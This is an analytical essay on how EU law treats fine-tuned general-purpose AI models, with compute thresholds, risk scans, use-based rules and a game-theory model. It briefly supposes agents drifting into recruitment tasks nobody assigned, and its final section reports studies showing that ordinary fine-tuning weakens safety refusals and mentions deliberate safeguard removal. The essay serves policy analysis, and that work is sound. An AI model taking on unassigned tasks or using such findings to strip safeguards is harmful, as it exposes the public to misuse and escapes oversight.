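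Unlike the limited duties that Williams and colleagues sketch, a compute threshold also gives companies no reason to avoid testing. Larkfield can normally test its refusals, find a problem and fix it without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. This benefit is real but too small to settle the matter.

The number of modified models is another reason for a high threshold. Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of them, and a regulator that asked for documents on each would mostly receive descriptions of trivial changes. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". As companies put more compute into modifying models, as Cursor did, the criterion will cover more modifications without needing amendment.

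Exempting small modifiers does not leave the base model unregulated, since its original provider keeps whatever duties it had. This is a good argument about capabilities, which a small fine-tune probably won't increase much, but it is less convincing about safeguards, which the same fine-tune might weaken.

### What compute leaves out

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It expects significant change to begin at a third, but offers no experimental evidence for this. Larkfield has more reason to worry about safety than about generality or capability, because its fine-tuning could leave the model just as able as before but more willing to answer harmful requests. *P* × *D* does not reflect whether the training data preserves or erodes refusals. A modifier could also train on five trillion tokens of text much like the original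 data and end up with a very similar model. The case for the threshold depends heavily on how often small fine-tunes do serious damage, which has to be determined by experiment.

Even as a measure of capability, compute becomes less accurate over time, because techniques like those Williams and colleagues describe get more out of a finished model. A company that applies 2026 methods to a 2024 base model may get more out of a third of the original compute than the original developer could have. The figure for the original compute may also be wrong. If it is too high, a company that relies on it would set its own limit too high and could pass the real limit without noticing.

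Distillation makes the problem worse. A modifier can train its model on examples written by a much stronger one, and so pass on some of the stronger model's ability in a fairly short training run. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model need not count. The compute used to generate the examples can count towards the 10²⁵ total, but for ordinary models the Commission includes only compute that directly updates the weights. The counted compute could therefore be small even when the gain in capability is large.

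Repeated modifications can add up to a large change even if none of them passes the one-third threshold. If three companies in a row each add 30% to the compute behind the version they received, the last model has 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the compute of the original. The guidelines have no explicit rule for adding up such changes when deciding who is a provider, although the total does count towards the systemic-risk threshold. Adding them up would be a sensible fix for chains like this one, but it would not affect Larkfield. Even if its changes were added up, Larkfield could fine-tune on 50,000 new conversations every month for more than 8,000 years before reaching a third.

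A company also can't tell from a sum of FLOP whether the effects on behaviour accumulate. A second fine-tune might worsen the damage from the first, leave it unchanged or happen to undo it. The rule treats all three cases alike, so the company would still have to test the model to find out which one applies.

The Commission is more cautious about changes that an original developer makes to its own model. It treats all versions that a developer derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, and for a systemic-risk model, the developer must keep assessing risk across all of them. It chose this approach because, according to the European Commission FAQ, "it is hard to define a good boundary" between relevant and irrelevant modifications. Yet it has drawn such a boundary for outside modifiers, at a third of the original model's training compute. The difference has a practical reason,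 since the original developer already has the staff and the test results. But if nobody can tell in advance which of a developer's own updates matter, it is hard to see why a customer's small updates should always be safe to ignore.

Enforcement also depends on information that modifiers may prefer not to disclose. Nobody outside the companies involved could have applied the one-third test to Composer 2 until a user spotted the name of its base model, and the calculation still relies on one employee's remark about a quarter of the compute. The AI Office can demand such figures, but it must first suspect that a base model exists.

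A defender can answer several of these objections by appealing to the underlying test. The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat a company as a provider if its modification used little compute but clearly raised systemic risk. This flexibility would help the rule catch dangerous changes, but companies below the threshold could no longer be sure whether they counted as providers. It would also bring the Commission close to the position of Hacker and Holweg, who want the change in risk to count explicitly alongside compute.

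Even the flexible version does not cover retrieval if the model is left unchanged. When Larkfield connects its assistant to the policy documents and lets it issue refunds, it uses no training compute and modifies no model, though these changes may affect customers more than the fine-tuning did. The Commission answers that a company building a product has separate duties as the provider of an AI system. Those duties are demanding only for high-risk uses, such as some in employment and law enforcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for most of them. A shop's customer-service assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop's main duty under the Act would be to let customers know that they are talking to a machine.

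## The case for tying duties to the change in risk

In a December 2025 paper, Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, call a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, false statements or help with biological weapons. They would not use compute as the only test of when a modifier becomes a provider, so a company that made such a change would become one even if the training used little compute.

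### The gap in Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act lists the ways another company can take over a provider's duties. One is by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This means a change that the provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules before it goes on the market) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The article has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

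Hacker and Holweg illustrate the gap with an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan. The resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act, however hateful it is, and the original provider was not involved in the fine-tuning. If only original providers had duties for models, nobody would have to evaluate the fine-tuned model or reduce its risks.

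They would therefore apply Article 25 to general-purpose models by analogy. They also rely on Recital 109, in the Act's preamble, which limits a provider's duties after a modification to the modification itself. They argue that this limit makes little sense if it applies only to original providers, who often don't know that anyone has modified their model. They concede that the text allows other readings.

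### Compute and consequence scanning

The strictest approach Hacker and Holweg consider treats every fine-tune as a potentially substantial modification until the company shows, with comprehensive tests, that the risks have not materially changed. This approach is justified by emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Because of such effects, they reject the idea that a small dataset makes a fine-tune safe by default. But they also think many downstream companies could not run comprehensive tests on every fine-tune.

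The opposite approach exempts small modifications, as the Commission does with its one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg like its clarity but object that it misses small changes with large effects, as well as changes to prompts and retrieval.

Their own "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the compute threshold and adds a risk scan. A company becomes a provider if it exceeds the threshold or if the scan finds a major risk from the modification, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. They accept such a high threshold only because the scan is meant to catch risky modifications that fall below it.

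Consequence scanning comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which manufacturers use to look for faults before a product is in use. A team lists the ways the product could fail and rates each for severity, likelihood and detectability. In a common version, the ratings run from 1 to 10, with 10 for the failures hardest to detect, and the team multiplies the three ratings to decide what to fix first. In consequence scanning, the team asks what each failure would do to everyone the product could affect. Hacker and Holweg do not give a rating scale or a score above which a risk counts as major.

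### How their cases come out

Retrieval from an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, while retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency would probably reveal a major risk. The maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals is a harder case, because a worker could die. Hacker and Holweg still would not treat its builder as a model provider. The evaluations required by Article 55 would often compare the assistant's answers with its database, so an assistant that accurately quoted the wrong manual would pass. Liability law already gives the builder a reason to choose the right manual.

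For retrieval, they reserve provider status for cases with "truly catastrophic consequences", and they note that such systems would probably count as high-risk anyway. A company therefore has to judge both how bad a failure would be and whether a model provider's duties would help prevent it. This is sensible, but it makes the result harder to predict from the risk ratings.

In Hacker and Holweg's fine-tuning example, a model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They suppose that the training data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation, and that the model learned a false connection. A scan would have found the danger beforehand because the reports contained personal data. The company that fine-tuned the model would become a provider no matter how little compute it had used, whereas one that trained on ordinary machinery data probably would not.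 It would owe the documentation duties of Articles 53 and 54, but the heavier duties of Article 55 only if the modification raised a systemic risk. They leave open whether false statements can raise such a risk.

A new system prompt is not normally a substantial change, but one that tells the model to produce hate speech or deceive people could make its author a provider. The same goes for customising a chatbot to pose as a doctor without safeguards. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is usually a substantial change, because it can alter how a model weighs competing aims. A company that uses it becomes a provider unless it can show that the risks have stayed stable, which gives the company a reason to test.

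### Larkfield's scan

Larkfield is far below the compute threshold, so everything depends on the scan. With invented ratings, part of it might look like this:

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an old returns deadline | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| Pays a refund that nobody owes | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Reveals one customer's details to another | 7 | 3 | 7 | 147 |
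| Answers a harmful request that the base model refused | 9 | ? | 8 | 72 to 720 |

The policy documents are an ordinary archive and would raise no concern. Hacker and Holweg's list of modifications doesn't include tools that act in other software, but the €200 limit keeps the damage from any one refund small.

The customer conversations are more of a problem because they contain names, addresses and perhaps the staff's suspicions about dishonest returns, which makes them more like the news reports than like machinery data. If Larkfield trained on them unedited, it could become a provider. Removing the names first would probably avoid this and would be worth doing anyway, but a compute threshold would never have prompted Larkfield to consider it.

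The last row shows the limits of the method, because Larkfield cannot rate the likelihood without testing whether its fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. Depending on what it guesses, this ranks as either a middling concern or by far the most serious one.

### Joint testing

Hacker and Holweg want the modifier to repeat the base model's tests on the new version and examine the differences, in addition to the original developer's general benchmarks and the modifier's tests in its own setting. If another company modifies the model again, it can compare its new version with the one it received in the same way.

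If the modifier has kept the base model, comparing it with the adapted model also helps settle who is responsible for a fault. In one of their examples, a company uses its own historical data to adapt a model to assess eligibility for car insurance, and the resulting chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the base model discriminates in the same way, its provider is ultimately responsible. If only the adapted model does, the fine-tuning is at fault. If the modifier has made an existing bias worse, both the provider and the modifier may be liable.

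This comparison can be unfair to the modifier. Suppose a base model's refusals are so fragile that almost any further training destroys them. The base model passes, Larkfield's version fails, and Larkfield gets the blame, although the original developer could have made the refusals more robust. Hacker and Holweg partly address this by still holding the original developer responsible in some cases where it failed to warn customers about known limitations. But a developer that never tested how fine-tuning affects its model would have no known limitation to warn about.

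The method also requires access to the base model. Larkfield can keep its download, but a company that fine-tunes through an API may lose access when the developer retires the model. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies of their models. They consider this feasible for the weights, which are gigabytes to terabytes in size, but not for the training data. If a developer deposited nothing, courts would presume that the fault was in its base model until the developer showed otherwise, for example by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral third party. This presumption would need new legislation.

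A second voluntary register would record the main features of modified models. The EU's existing database covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions of them, not the models. The presumption would give original developers a reason to use the repository, though some might still refuse to hand over valuable weights. Modifiers would have no comparable reason to register, and a company that prefers not to name its base model could choose not to.

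### Lighter duties for smaller changes and firms

At present, a company that modifies a model either becomes a provider or has no duties concerning the model. Hacker and Holweg want the Commission or the legislature to create two intermediate tracks. A company that makes a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, with the effort proportionate to the change. A company that makes a minor one would only have to carry out and document the scan, though it would remain subject to liability law.

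Tying duties to the change in risk would correct a weakness in the current law as they read it. If Larkfield became the provider of an ordinary modified model today, it would mainly have to document its changes and training data, which might not reveal anything about the model's refusals. Evaluating how the risks had changed would be much more useful.

Small firms that mainly customise existing models could concentrate on the scan, follow established codes of conduct and fill in documentation templates. This would save them work without changing their liability for harm, but they would still have to do the scan, which needs the most judgement. A retailer might find it easier to run a ready-made refusal test than to rate dangers it has never encountered.

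### What a scan can miss

Hacker and Holweg reject an automatic exemption for small fine-tunes because harmless-looking training can have unexpected effects. But a scan done before testing can find only effects that someone expects. They assume that well-curated industrial data will generally pass the scan, and when it does, any unexpected effects of training on that data will be missed.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that with deep learning there is no general guarantee that anyone can predict the effects of further training before seeing the new data. They know of no technique that reliably bounds the change, and doubt that one will appear soon.

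Hacker and Holweg can reply that they also recommend comparative testing. In their summary of cases, a minor fine-tuner becomes a provider if the scan "shows emergent misalignment", which only a test of the finished model could reveal. But if every company has to test every fine-tune, their proposal comes close to the strict approach they found too burdensome. A workable compromise would be a short, standard set of tests for every fine-tune, with a full evaluation only if those tests or the scan found a problem.

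Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure the change in behaviour directly. Testers estimate both models' abilities in several broad areas and add up the differences:

*d* = Σ |*C*(original) − *C*(altered)|

If a model's scores in four areas go from 4, 3, 5 and 2 to 4, 4, 3 and 2, the distance is 3. A regulator could treat the altered model as new above some threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set. But the formula counts improvements and losses alike, and the distance would be close to zero for a model that kept its abilities but lost its refusals. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. A measure that includes tendencies would be more important for Larkfield, but they leave it to future work.

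### Predictability, and the distance from the Commission

A company can calculate its compute in advance, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a risk is major. Hacker and Holweg reply that the threshold still gives a clear answer for the largest modifications. For smaller ones, they think a test of substantial modification must ultimately depend on risk.

EU product law already uses standards of this kind. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which treats a modified product as new if the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and brings a different hazard or a higher risk. A similar definition will apply to machinery from January 2027. For medical software, official guidance gives examples of significant and insignificant changes, with a flowchart. CERRE is a think tank that received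 support or input for the paper's series from Apple and Microsoft, among others.

CERRE suggests similar lists for high-risk AI systems, and possibly a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial one. Hacker and Holweg's cases could start such a list for models. However, CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment to compare against. Larkfield can keep the base model and compare its behaviour with the modified model's, but this won't show which risks the original developer considered acceptable.

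The analogy with Article 25 has the same weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that its definition of substantial modification "does not directly translate" to general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose. Hacker and Holweg borrow the article's idea of a change in risk more than its wording, but their proposal also depends on an intended purpose. They would excuse a modification that worsens one risk if it reduces others that matter more for that purpose, and it is unclear which risks matter more for a general-purpose model.

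The European Commission also cites the Blue Guide, but the Commission's test covers only generality, capabilities and systemic risk. False accusations against a professor would probably not meet that test. Hacker and Holweg would instead count any significant change in a risk relevant under the Act. They would also sometimes treat a company as a model provider because of its prompts or retrieval, even if it had not modified the model itself. The two positions are closest on a cheap fine-tune that clearly raises systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg were responding to the April 2025 draft.

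They depart further from the Commission over names. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider. By analogy, they argue, a company that offers its staff an existing model as "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a model provider even if it changes no weights, though calling it "UnicornGPT" would not have this effect. *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS's guide to the Commission's approach, describes a company that sells a modestly fine-tuned chatbot under its own brand and remains only a system provider. The company behind an assistant called LarkfieldGPT could therefore have a model provider's duties under the first reading but not the second.

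In June 2026, Teichmann still described the threshold for fine-tuners as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. He suggested two possible criteria for guidance: how far a model's behaviour had changed, or whether the company had repurposed it for a high-risk use. A regulator could apply the second criterion without comparing the original and fine-tuned models.

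## The case for regulating the use instead of the model

Larkfield could use the same fine-tuned model for its customer-service assistant and for a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A customer might miss out on a refund because of the assistant's mistake, but a mistake by the ranking tool might keep someone from getting a job. People who want to regulate uses would attach more duties to the ranking tool, regardless of how much Larkfield had changed the model. They argue that harm always occurs in a particular use, and that usually only the company running the product can measure how well it works in that use.

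A score on a general test can be a poor guide to how well a model will work in a particular setting. Suppose a medical model flags 95% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. On a benchmark where half the patients are ill, 95% of the flagged patients are ill. In a clinic that sees 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, the same error rates produce 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the warnings are right. The original developer could not have tested for this without knowing who visits the clinic. A lender has a similar problem, because the number of good borrowers it turns away depends on who applies and where it sets the cut-off.

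The dangers also depend on the use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) points out that concerns about a chatbot for medical screening may not apply to a grammar checker built on similar technology. Rules about the use also cover the finished product, including its prompts, documents and tools, which a compute threshold does not measure.

### High-risk systems in the AI Act

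The AI Act already regulates finished products this way. A company that builds a model into a system is the provider of that system, while the model's provider keeps its separate duties under Articles 53 and 55. The demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and, as CERRE explains, systems for listed purposes in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, test its accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. Before launch, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most of the listed uses. The provider must also monitor the system after launch.

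A company can take on these duties without training anything. Under the current text of *Article 25*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a company becomes the provider of an existing system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company hasn't changed any weights, so the Commission's one-third threshold would not affect it, but it is now the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool.

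The other main route is to substantially modify a system that is already high-risk. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to consider existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' video recordings. These changes are probably substantial if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

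CERRE's other variants are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and whether they count as substantial depends largely on what the first assessment covered. A provider that describes its system broadly at the start can avoid some later reassessments, but it should then have to do more initial testing.

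A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. The Commission's Blue Guide lets a company skip tests of anything the modification did not affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but a company that has retrained a language model may not know which behaviours are unaffected until it has tested them.

### The amendments of 2026

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

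A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A company that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without the required tests, as long as it made no significant design changes. The amendment does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether another round of fine-tuning would end the exemption. A company might leave a mediocre model as it is to avoid that risk.

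Other amendments should make testing easier for downstream companies. When a company takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the initial provider must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably say this in their terms.

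Companies that supply a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. If Larkfield built its hiring tool on downloaded weights, it would seem to need an agreement with the original developer. A developer with thousands of anonymous downloaders probably could not negotiate with each of them. The amendments also allow fines for breaching either of these duties to cooperate, which gives larger suppliers more reason to respond.

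Different authorities would usually supervise the two companies. The AI Office oversees most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A national authority would oversee Larkfield's hiring tool, even though only the AI Office has powers over the base model. If the tool discriminated because of something in the base model, neither authority could deal with the whole problem alone.

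### Changes approved in advance

American rules for medical devices offer a practical way to handle frequent updates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many devices before they go on sale, and a significant change normally needs another authorisation. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of devices with AI software can get some changes approved in advance. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the maker can then make those changes without a separate authorisation for each. A plan should contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*.

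Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to read patients' messages and flag the urgent ones. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new messages from the same clinics. The company would test each new version on 2,000 messages labelled by doctors and never used for training. If 200 of these were urgent, the plan might require the new version to flag at least 190 of them, and to do no worse than the current version in any age group. The company could not use a version that failed. A change outside the plan, such as reading X-rays as well, could need a new application.

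The main advantage is that the company sets the pass mark before it sees the results, so it cannot decide afterwards that a near miss is good enough. Similarly, when a system keeps learning after launch, the AI Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in its first conformity assessment.

Larkfield could use the same method voluntarily. Before each retraining, it could set limits on how many more of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI the new version may answer than the base model does, and on how many mistakes it may make about the returns policy. Writing these limits down would take an afternoon and would prevent a later argument between the people who want to launch and the people who ran the tests.

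However, a plan can only cover effects that someone thought to test for, and a change may have effects outside the product. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. The ward system was calibrated to the old estimates, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor's system could pass its own tests, and only the hospital could notice the problem.

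### Liability for a modified product

Product liability applies after a use has caused harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that this strict liability now extends to software developers and providers of AI systems. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

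The European Union's definition of a substantial modification uses any threshold set in the relevant product-safety rules. If those rules set none, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. These conditions are close to the risk-based test that Hacker and Holweg propose, except that they exclude any change the manufacturer foresaw, however risky it is.

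The new rules cover products that companies launch or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that start date one day earlier. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they later undergo a substantial modification or update. A company that keeps fine-tuning an old product could bring it under the new rules without noticing.

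Larkfield's assistant might advise a customer to descale a kettle with a mixture that gives off chlorine gas. If the base model would have warned against the mixture, the fine-tuning has increased the risk. Larkfield and the original developer could still argue over whether the developer had foreseen this kind of change.

Liability gives a company a reason to test without prescribing the tests, and it can apply to uses that legislators did not list. But the directive covers only injury, property damage and loss of data. Purely financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger it, so an applicant wrongly rejected by the hiring tool, or a borrower turned down by a lender's model, would have to rely on other laws.

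### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer and colleagues use game theory to test what happens when safety rules apply only to the downstream company. Their game has an original developer, a downstream company and a regulator, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for either company or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue from the finished product.
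3. The original developer pays to bring the technology to a safety level β₀.
4. The downstream company pays to raise it further, to β₁.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version of the game, revenue depends only on the final level of safety, and the companies' profits are:

Original developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Downstream company: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

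Here δ is the original developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two companies' costs. Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rule, each company contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. The developer would gain nothing by contributing less, because the downstream company would still add only 0.25 and the revenue would fall.

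Now the regulator requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of 0.40, below its product's current 0.50. The company must meet this requirement whatever the developer contributes, and it can still make a small profit if it does all the work. The developer therefore contributes nothing. It loses some revenue but saves its entire cost, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

The formulas give these results for an equal split:

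| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream company must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream company must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, downstream company 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the paper's example, the companies can bargain over their shares of the revenue, and a rule requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the downstream company makes no profit, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. That loss is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some minimum that lowers safety. Such a minimum is always below the level the companies would have reached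 without it. With an equal split and the same costs, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe.

Rules for both companies can make both better off, as the last row shows. The companies would like to promise each other more safety, but once the developer has done its part, the downstream company earns more by doing less than it promised. A binding rule prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

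Someone who favours regulating the use could accept all this and ask for stricter rules downstream. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, and in the third row a strict rule for the downstream company alone doubles the product's safety. But it leaves that company with no profit, while the developer does better than in any other row. In this example, the benefit of adding a rule for the developer is a fairer division of the cost, which may decide whether small downstream companies stay in business.

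### What the result depends on

The paper contains no data about real companies, so how far the result applies depends on how realistic the game is. Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version where companies invest in both performance and safety. A safety minimum still backfired, again when it was set just below the unregulated level of safety. In an example with three downstream companies in different fields, a minimum for those companies alone reduced safety in two of the fields.

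All versions treat safety as a single number that either company can supply. This is reasonable for something like filtering out toxic language, which either could do. It is less reasonable for a clinic's test on its own patients, because the developer could not have done that test, so a rule requiring it would not lead the developer to do less. A rule seems most likely to backfire when it demands general qualities, such as robust refusals, that the developer could have provided more cheaply.

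The downstream company in the game can only add safety or leave it unchanged, so the game omits companies that accidentally weaken a model's refusals, one of Larkfield's main concerns. Including them would probably strengthen the case for some downstream duties, because a developer's safety work would be less useful if nobody checked whether it survived the downstream company's changes.

The game also assumes that the developer adjusts its work to the rules its customer faces. This is plausible if the two have a contract and the customer brings in much of the developer's revenue. A developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to train a less safe model just because European hiring tools have to pass a test. It would have to maintain a separate model for those tools or disappoint its other customers.

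In the EU, the largest developers also have safety duties, so the law for their models is closer to the last row of the table than to the second. The warning matters more for smaller general-purpose models, whose providers mainly have to supply documentation, and for any country that regulates only how models are used.

### Uses that are hard to pin down

Laufer and colleagues mention a more familiar objection, that rules for downstream companies alone could burden small firms and miss the large ones with the most influence over the technology. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting small and medium-sized companies submit simplified documentation for high-risk systems, an option that the 2026 amendments extend to slightly larger companies. All of these companies still have to test their systems, which seems right for a hiring tool or a lender's scoring system because the harm to a rejected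 applicant does not depend on the vendor's size.

A better objection is that regulating use duplicates testing, which is the main argument for testing upstream. If 500 companies build hiring tools on a base model that undervalues CVs with employment gaps, each has to discover the bias separately, and some will not. The new duty to pass on known limitations would help if the developer had looked for this bias. If the developer ran a common set of employment tests, each company would only need to test what depends on its own jobs and applicants.

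It can also be unclear what the use is. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that providers are responsible for describing a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. A vendor of recruiting software can do this easily. CERRE gives a harder example, in which an employer provides all its staff with a general assistant and the HR department then uses it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. If this makes the employer a provider of a high-risk system, many ordinary companies will become providers too. If it does not, the assistant may influence hiring without any of the tests that a purpose-built tool would need.

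Agents make this worse. An agent with access to a company's systems might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases and that further guidance may be needed. An employer could reduce the problem by blocking the agent's access to applicants' files. It is also easier to check what an agent can access than what it is intended to do.

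Some dangers have little to do with a system's intended use. Larkfield's customer-service assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act would not require Larkfield to test its refusals. Yet if fine-tuning had weakened them, anyone with access to the shop's website might get help with malware from the assistant. A defender of use-based rules can reply that few criminals need the assistant when they can download a model and remove its safeguards themselves. This is a fair reply for open-weight models, but less so for a closed model whose safeguards are otherwise hard to remove. The size of this gap in use-based rules depends on how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, and by how much.

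## How much a small fine-tune changes behaviour

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost completely. The size of the effect depends heavily on the base model and the training data, neither of which a compute threshold measures. People can also remove safeguards on purpose with very little training, but unintended weakening is the harder problem for regulators.

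### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of conversations about pictures. Each training run made one pass through the data. Before and after training, they sent each model HEx-PHI, their own set of 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmful-response rate is the share of answers rated 5, the worst rating.

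| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, fully harmful answers rose from 18 to 105. The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

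Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the model's refusals further, but more passes through the data did not always do so, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

Both models are now long out of date, and one might have hoped that later safety training would hold up better.

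### Results on newer models

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran a similar experiment on four small open models from 2024 and 2025. They trained LoRA adapters for one pass on harmless data from up to five fields, and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field, the model refused less than before. These are the average refusal rates for the three datasets that they tried on all four models:

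| Base model | Before | After maths | After code | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% |

Training on maths did little harm, while training on Dolly lowered every model's score by at least 26 points. Training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B but eliminated most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but a fall of 64 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

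A regulator could not solve this by lowering the compute threshold, because the harmless and the harmful code fine-tunes were both tiny. The scan that Hacker and Holweg propose would probably also have missed the problem, because nothing about a set of ordinary programming exercises suggests that a model trained on it will start helping criminals.

The study closest to Larkfield's situation is *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, which trained open chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. The base models gave strong refusals to 42.6% of the adversarial prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests. After training, the average fell to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data, so Larkfield has a safety reason as well as a legal one to remove names and addresses.

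Seth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. If each consultation averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tune used 4 million tokens. Meta trained the base model on up to 9 trillion, so the Commission's one-third threshold is up to 3 trillion, or 750,000 times the fine-tune's total.

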